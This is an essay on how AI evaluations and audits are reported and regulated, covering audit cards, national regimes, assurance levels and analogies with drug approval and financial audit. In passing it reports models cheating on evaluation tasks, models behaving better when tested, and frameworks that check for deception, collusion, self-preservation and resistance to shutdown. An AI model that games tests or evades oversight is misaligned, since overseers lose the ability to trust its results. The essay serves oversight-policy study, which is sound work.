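Reporting schemes see limited use. Reuel and colleagues describe most of them as proposals on paper. Their own scheme has a working website, and they plan to integrate it with Hugging Face. They are also in contact with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, but that doesn't show that either has adopted it. Transluce definitely uses AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

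Government guidance is also asking evaluators to disclose more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants them to define a test's purpose before running it and refer to that purpose in the report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, adds conflicts of interest to the minimum that every evaluator should disclose. Disclosure of such conflicts was the weakest point in Staufer and colleagues' survey, but the advice is voluntary.

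### A worked audit card

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26 June 2026, is a good test of the format because METR is unusually open about its working conditions. Here is a short audit card based on what METR published:

| Part of the card | Disclosed | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | METR tested ability more than alignment because it considers ability the main limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models | Why these tasks suit this particular decision |
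| Assumptions | If OpenAI catches open misbehaviour, it would also detect more worrying tendencies | A test of that assumption |
| Limitations | None of the time-horizon estimates is robust | – |
| Auditor identity | METR as an organisation | Names, number and expertise of the staff |
| Scope | Final model and a "railfree" version; ability in software and AI research | When the findings lapse; any plan to repeat the test |
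| Method | Task suite, agent software, three ways of treating cheating, confidence intervals | Number of runs; computing budget |
| Access and resources | Both versions through a programming interface, the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide, and OpenAI's answers to questions about risk | Start and end dates; working days; staff time |
| Integrity | A non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI had to review and approve the post; METR takes no pay but receives free access | How OpenAI selected METR; the agreement's text |
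| Review | METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review | Any independent review; a procedure for corrections |

The evaluation itself doesn't mention payment, so the information on pay comes from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A reader has to search METR's website to complete the card, and the format should make such searches unnecessary.

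The integrity row is the most valuable. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A reader who saw only the phrase "independent external evaluation" might have assumed that METR could publish whatever it found.

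The missing dates are the most serious gap, and METR could have given them in one sentence. METR had trouble measuring the model because it cheated so often, and with more time METR might have been able to repair the affected tasks and run them again. Without knowing how long METR had, readers can't tell whether the results are uncertain because the scientific problem is hard or because the deadline was short.

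METR could also easily have included an expiry condition, for example that its conclusion about automated AI research would lapse if OpenAI trained the model further or gave it substantially better tools.

### Burden, confidentiality and unverifiable claims

Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reporting takes time that evaluators often lack. They present their checklist as a flexible guide and don't expect every question to apply to every test. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template and argue that a common format saves work because a team in a hurry no longer has to decide what to include. Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical of forms because developers have rarely adopted such documentation, so their system collects most of its information automatically.

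Evaluators can fairly object that documenting every prompt and setting by hand is a burden. But that hardly excuses the most common omissions in the survey, such as who paid for the test, how many people worked on it and when it started. Evaluators already know these facts and could write them down in a few minutes.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because a sample question from a bioweapons test might help an attacker, and a published test set may end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the name of the pathogen removed. If details are too dangerous to publish even in part, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public,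 trusted institutions and the developer.

A statement from an outside body helps only if readers trust that body and know what it examined. The statement that "elicitation followed best practice" would be much weaker than a statement that two named specialists had read the prompts and rerun part of the test. The developer may also have redaction rights that limit what an evaluator can disclose. But safety rarely requires hiding how long a test lasted or who funded it, so an evaluator should at least explain why such facts are missing.

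The remaining objection is that evaluators and developers can fill in a card with claims nobody can check. Staufer and colleagues reply that other fields also have fraud and deal with it through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action. Explicit disclosure makes both easier. If a developer falsely writes that outsiders tested a model for 20 days, a former employee or an auditor can disprove the claim, but they have nothing to disprove if the report omits the length of the test. In Illinois, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk would also break the law.

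A true and complete card can still describe a poor test. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer meets a duty to disclose by publishing something incomplete, flattering or methodologically weak. A neat card could make this worse by making a weak test look professional. Readers can guard against this by comparing the result with someone else's, but there is seldom another result to compare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported the score for 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs in their database. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases.

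## How whole evaluation regimes are designed and compared

Judging a whole evaluation regime requires knowing whether its rules would keep producing good reports and whether anyone would have to act on a bad result. A good report on one evaluator's test of one model doesn't show either. Governments and companies have built very different regimes.

Six criteria are enough to compare them:

- Legal force: what happens to a developer that refuses to evaluate its model.
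- Independence: who picks the evaluator, pays it and can end its work.
- Access: what the evaluator can insist on seeing, whatever the developer would prefer to show.
- Timing: whether the result arrives while the decision it concerns is still open.
- Precision of method: whether two competent evaluators who read the rule would run comparable tests.
- Power to act: whether somebody who learns of a bad result can make the developer change, delay or withdraw the model.

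A total score across the six criteria would be misleading, because strength on one often can't make up for weakness on another. For example, a regulator's power to withdraw a model from the market is of little use if nobody can find out what the model does. Similarly, an evaluator with complete access may discover a serious danger but be unable to stop the release.

Legal force is also hard to judge, because people don't always treat a text as its formal status suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the Central Bank's guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Comparing only statutes would therefore make both countries look more permissive than they are.

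### Four families of regime

Schwab and colleagues sort the evaluation rules in their survey into four families, which differ mainly in who must evaluate and where the pressure to do so comes from.

Binding duties on developers are the rarest arrangement, and the EU is the only clear example. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create similar duties, but none had passed when the survey closed in July 2026. Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024. Two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form, and both noted that the government in office since March 2026 hasn't supported it.

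In the UK, Japan and Canada, the state builds its own ability to test models, and developers take part by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models companies choose to submit. Canada's 2026 strategy commits the government to expanding its institute but creates no matching duty for developers. A Canadian expert said the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

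Japan fits this family less well. Its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI uses check sheets to set testing requirements for suppliers, with checks before release and after a major update to the model. Much of the pressure to test therefore comes from the state as a customer, and a developer that doesn't sell to the Japanese government can ignore the guideline.

Singapore and India publish methods without requiring anyone to use them. Singapore's AI Verify framework and its starter kit for testing applications built on language models are quite specific. The country's guides cover red-teaming and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model, and AI Verify names particular technical attacks. This helps a small company that wants to test its chatbot but can't afford to design its own tests, though it doesn't make an unwilling company test. In India, a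 committee has proposed red-teaming and independent audits for financial firms, but its proposals aren't rules.

In Australia and the UAE, the binding rules come from bodies that already had power over certain organisations for other reasons. New South Wales requires its own agencies to use a framework to assess whether they can shut a system down without resistance, and whether the system shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. In Dubai's financial free zone, the data protection commissioner uses existing powers to accredit the organisations that certify AI systems.

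Borrowing an existing regulator's authority is quick to set up because the regulator already knows the firms and can punish them. But that authority covers only those firms, which can seldom test the underlying model themselves. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions in rules for particular sectors. Only four of the provisions addressed to providers are about evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of those four is enforceable.

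### Institutes that can test but not act

Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Its powers also apply in France and Germany, two of the other ten jurisdictions. That leaves eight where no such body can act on its findings: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK.

One argument for keeping testers and enforcers apart is that a developer may show more to an institute that can't punish it, and its engineers may answer questions more openly. India uses this reasoning for incident reports, which organisations could send to a planned national database without the threat of a penalty.

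But separation only works if the tester can pass a serious finding to someone who does have power. A government can arrange this fairly easily, since the institute already exists and a law would only have to say who receives its findings and what they may do with them. Schwab and colleagues similarly see the gap more in the bodies' mandates than in their technical capacity. Until such a law exists, an institute abroad could try to alert the AI Office, although its agreement with the developer may forbid it to share what it learned.

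The AI Office may have the opposite problem. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that it has too few resources for its mandate, which their survey would not show because it records a body's powers on paper, not its staff or budget. Developers could then end up leading the implementation of the rules meant to constrain them. The Office has sought outside help in five areas of systemic risk. One is loss of control, where METR has a contract to support the Office's assessment methods.

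### Six arrangements compared

The survey leaves out the United States, so it doesn't cover the new state audit laws. It also excludes voluntary industry commitments, such as the embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI. Adding these gives six arrangements:

| Arrangement | Legal force | Independence | Access | Timing | Precision of method | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers (EU) | Binding law, with detail in a voluntary code | Developer tests; signatories add outsiders of their choice; officials can appoint their own | Officials can demand it, but its extent is untested | For signatories, before release and then regularly | Conditions for quality, no fixed tests | Yes, up to withdrawal from the market |
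| State as evaluator (UK, Japan, Canada) | None for most developers; Japan binds its suppliers | Strong towards companies, weaker towards the government | By agreement | Before release if the developer cooperates | The institute decides | Advice only; Japan can refuse to buy |
| Published methods (Singapore, India) | None | The user decides | Whatever the user has | The user decides | Fairly high in Singapore | None |
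| Borrowed authority (Australia, UAE) | Strong for agencies or licensed firms | Mostly self-assessment, with some outside reviewers | Usually the finished product | Around purchase and use | Mostly questions and checklists | Over the agency or firm, not the developer |
| State audit (Illinois) | Binding law from 2028 | Developer chooses and pays, under conflict rules | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Yearly, whatever the release date | Auditing standards that barely exist yet | Indirect, through the attorney general |
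| Voluntary embedding (Anthropic, OpenAI) | A contract | Varies greatly between evaluators | The deepest so far | During training and internal use | The evaluator decides within an agreed scope | None; publicity and internal pressure |

The arrangement with the deepest access has no legal force, and it is not yet settled how much access officials can get under the one with the greatest power to act. This matters if, for example, a company has a new model that can help novices grow a dangerous virus, is using it internally in May and plans to release it in June.

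An embedded evaluator with the right expertise is the most likely to discover this in May. It could warn the managers, but its contract might prevent it from telling the public, as Transluce's would for a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The UK institute might also discover it if the company had submitted the model. An auditor in Illinois could arrive six months later and would mainly check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. A bank in Dubai or an agency in Sydney could refuse to buy the product but would be unlikely to think of running this test. The AI Office could restrict the model in Europe, but the developer would normally have until the day of release to send its report.

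The people who knew in May would therefore have no power to stop the release, and the officials who could stop it would probably find out in June. A law could fix this by requiring evaluators to report severe findings to a regulator at once. It would also have to require developers to host the evaluators, because a company with a choice would have an obvious reason to refuse evaluators who report to the state.

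### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can have the same name and support very different claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a claim it supports | What it can't rule out |
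|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; a gap between the documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
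| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | The company has kept to agreed limits, even assuming that it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

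The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2 it relies mostly on evidence it gathers itself, but assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor assumes only that its monitoring works. AAL-4 is meant for parties that don't trust each other at all, such as the United States and China if they ever agreed on limits and wanted to check each other's compliance.

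Higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit can be right about the system it examined and still give a false impression of the developer, which the proposal calls an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find that a public chatbot is well protected but never be shown a riskier model that employees use. The company might also give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit, so that the tested version no longer matches the one in use. Someone who stole the model's weights from a poorly guarded server could bypass the chatbot's filters.

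In January 2026 the proposal placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. It counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. It forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible in the first half of 2026, given investment in security procedures and standard methods. With significant spending, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, although both dates are very uncertain.

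The embedded evaluations announced since then partly meet AAL-2. Apollo Research has enough time inside OpenAI, at four months, and deep enough access to checkpoints and training data, but it is studying subversion by models, not the company's safety practices as a whole. METR's work at Anthropic is broader and probably closer to AAL-2. The compulsory audit in Illinois might not even reach AAL-1, because AAL-1 includes running the auditor's own tests on the model and an Illinois auditor may need only documents and interviews.

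*Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, so the fine alone gives a developer little financial reason to buy a deeper audit than the law requires.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an AI insurance company, and some of their employers would probably get more work if regulators adopted it. This is a reason to check the recommendations carefully, but the levels are useful even to someone who rejects the recommendations, because an auditor who applies the levels must state what it took on trust.

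The levels don't measure legal force or the power to act. If nobody can restrain a company, an AAL-4 audit would describe a problem there extremely reliably but wouldn't correct it.

### What drug approval and financial audit can teach

Other industries have had outside checks for decades, and two of them show quite different ways to organise the work. This is roughly how they operate in the United States:

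| Criterion | Drug approval | Financial audit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | No sale of a new drug without approval | Compulsory every year for listed companies |
| Independence | The manufacturer arranges the trials, and government scientists review them | The company pays a private firm, and a public oversight board inspects the firm |
| Access | Trial data, plus inspections of trial sites and factories | Accounts, records and staff |
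| Timing | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | After each financial year |
| Precision of method | The manufacturer fixes the trial plan and measures of success in advance | Detailed accounting and auditing standards, plus professional judgement |
| Power to act | The agency can refuse or withdraw approval | The auditor can give an adverse opinion, and the securities regulator can take action |

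Drug approval relies heavily on tests that the manufacturer organises and pays for. Patients are protected because the manufacturer has to commit to a plan beforehand, submit the data to experts it didn't choose, and wait for their answer. Self-assessment is therefore less of a weakness when a company needs permission to proceed. In the EU, by contrast, an AI developer can release its model on the day it submits its report.

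Governments have often introduced safety rules in response to disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the United States made approval of drugs before sale compulsory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. It didn't require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked until after the thalidomide disaster of 1957 to 1961. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders supported a federal safety law in 1926, believing that aeroplanes wouldn't reach their full commercial potential without one.

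The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. An approved drug stays the same, whereas a developer may change its model within weeks. A drug has a stated use, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Trials can measure a drug's effect on patients, but researchers can't recruit real terrorists for a trial of a model. Drug trials can take years, by which time most AI models would be obsolete. An unsold drug in a laboratory poses little danger to the public, while an unreleased model can break into another company's computers. A model may also behave better because it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

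Approval before release might still suit AI for a narrow set of dangers. For example, a developer could need a regulator's approval of its evidence on biological weapons, without the regulator reviewing everything else the model does. Even then, the regulator would have to decide within weeks, and the approval would have to lapse if the model changed significantly.

Financial audit fits AI better in some respects, because auditors examine a changing organisation, see confidential material and publish a conclusion for outsiders. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor can also say so in its formal opinion, which readers take as a bad sign. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that AI auditors similarly count it against a developer when it withholds evidence without a good reason. Developers would then have less incentive to refuse evaluators access to their staff or training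 records.

The auditing profession's main failures concern independence. Auditors missed or tolerated huge frauds at the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Existing rules treat a client as a potential threat to independence if it provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. A specialist AI auditor could hardly meet that standard, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent, or eleven to keep each below 10 per cent, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it.

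AI also lacks the agreed measures that make accounts comparable. Accountants can say how large an error has to be before it matters to investors, but nobody has agreed how much more capable a model has to become before an earlier audit no longer applies. A company can correct last year's accounts, whereas correcting an AI audit is of little use after somebody has released a virus. The public also often believes that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. People would probably misunderstand an "audited" AI model in the same way, perhaps with worse consequences.

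### How much a rule should specify

People who design these regimes disagree about how detailed the rules should be. A fixed test makes results comparable and violations easy to prove. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* argues that standard assessments, unlike isolated audits, create consistent expectations and help organisations learn from each other. It also points out that many organisations can't afford to design their own assessments.

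The opposing argument is that AI changes too quickly for this. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back better methods and create a false sense of security. Extra procedures could also discourage new evaluators from entering a field that badly needs them. Once a test is fixed, developers can train for it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* itself found a need for more flexibility after testing its framework on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewing six experts.

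Open wording adapts more easily, but it lets the developer choose its own test. It may also be less flexible than its supporters expect. Schwab and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies without official guidance build compliance systems around their own interpretation of a law, and that these systems become expensive to change. If a regulator waits five years to say what "appropriate testing" means, every large developer may already have settled on its own answer and may resist a common one.

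Some writers would avoid the dispute by regulating outcomes. The state would penalise harm and leave companies to work out how to prevent it. This makes sense for frequent, limited harms, because a company that keeps causing them will keep paying. It is much weaker for catastrophes, which may be so rare that a careless company never has to pay for one, or so large that the company could not pay for the damage.

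A precise threshold for computing power does not always settle how a model is classified. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but lets the developer argue that it doesn't. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore in the EU's strictest class unless its developer can show otherwise, but outside South Korea's class. The EU's design seems better for severe risks, because a developer has a strong incentive to explain why its model is in the wrong class, while nobody has the same incentive to report a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

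#### Testing the middle course

The obvious compromise is to put a firm duty in the statute and the details in a text that experts can update. Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce that would publish new standards for evaluations perhaps every twelve months, or sooner after an alert. It would also identify evaluations for which standards do more harm than good.

With AI abilities doubling every four months, yearly updates would fall far behind the newest models. The taskforce would need to revise the test questions and pass marks more often than it revises the general procedure. Paskov and colleagues also expect the taskforce could have trouble matching industry salaries, and rules on consensus and conflicts of interest could slow it down. Relaxing those rules would make it faster but easier for companies to influence.

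Governments often seem not to write the detailed rules delegated to them. Of the 101 legal and policy texts that Schwab and colleagues examined, only six are binding secondary rules, such as regulations made under a statute. Just one of these, Korea's enforcement decree, belongs to a general AI law. Delegation can also narrow a duty. The Korean government, for example, uses the decree to define which defence and security systems are exempt from the law.

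The delegated text may also lack force. The EU has followed the middle course more closely than anyone else, with a short duty in Article 55 and a detailed Code. But a developer can decline to sign the Code, and the Commission can no longer give it general validity. A stronger version would apply the detailed text to every developer by default and let developers depart from it only if they published their reasons. Schwab and colleagues call such rules "comply-or-explain" benchmarks when a body with enforcement powers issues them. They found only 32 of these benchmarks among 382 provisions (about 8 per cent).

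The compromise works better if legislators decide separately whether to fix the method and who chooses it if they don't, two questions that the dispute tends to combine. A law can leave the method open without letting the developer choose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors define their own measures within a standard process, and California will examine the methods that an organisation proposes before designating it as a verifier. An independent evaluator can then adopt a better test soon after someone invents it, without waiting for a committee.

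Letting evaluators choose their own tests makes results harder to compare. A regulator could limit this problem by requiring a small common set of tests for every frontier model and letting evaluators spend the rest of their time as they see fit. Developers would still train for the common set, so a good score on it would mean little by itself. But if a model did very well on the common tests and badly on the evaluator's own, the regulator would know to investigate the difference.
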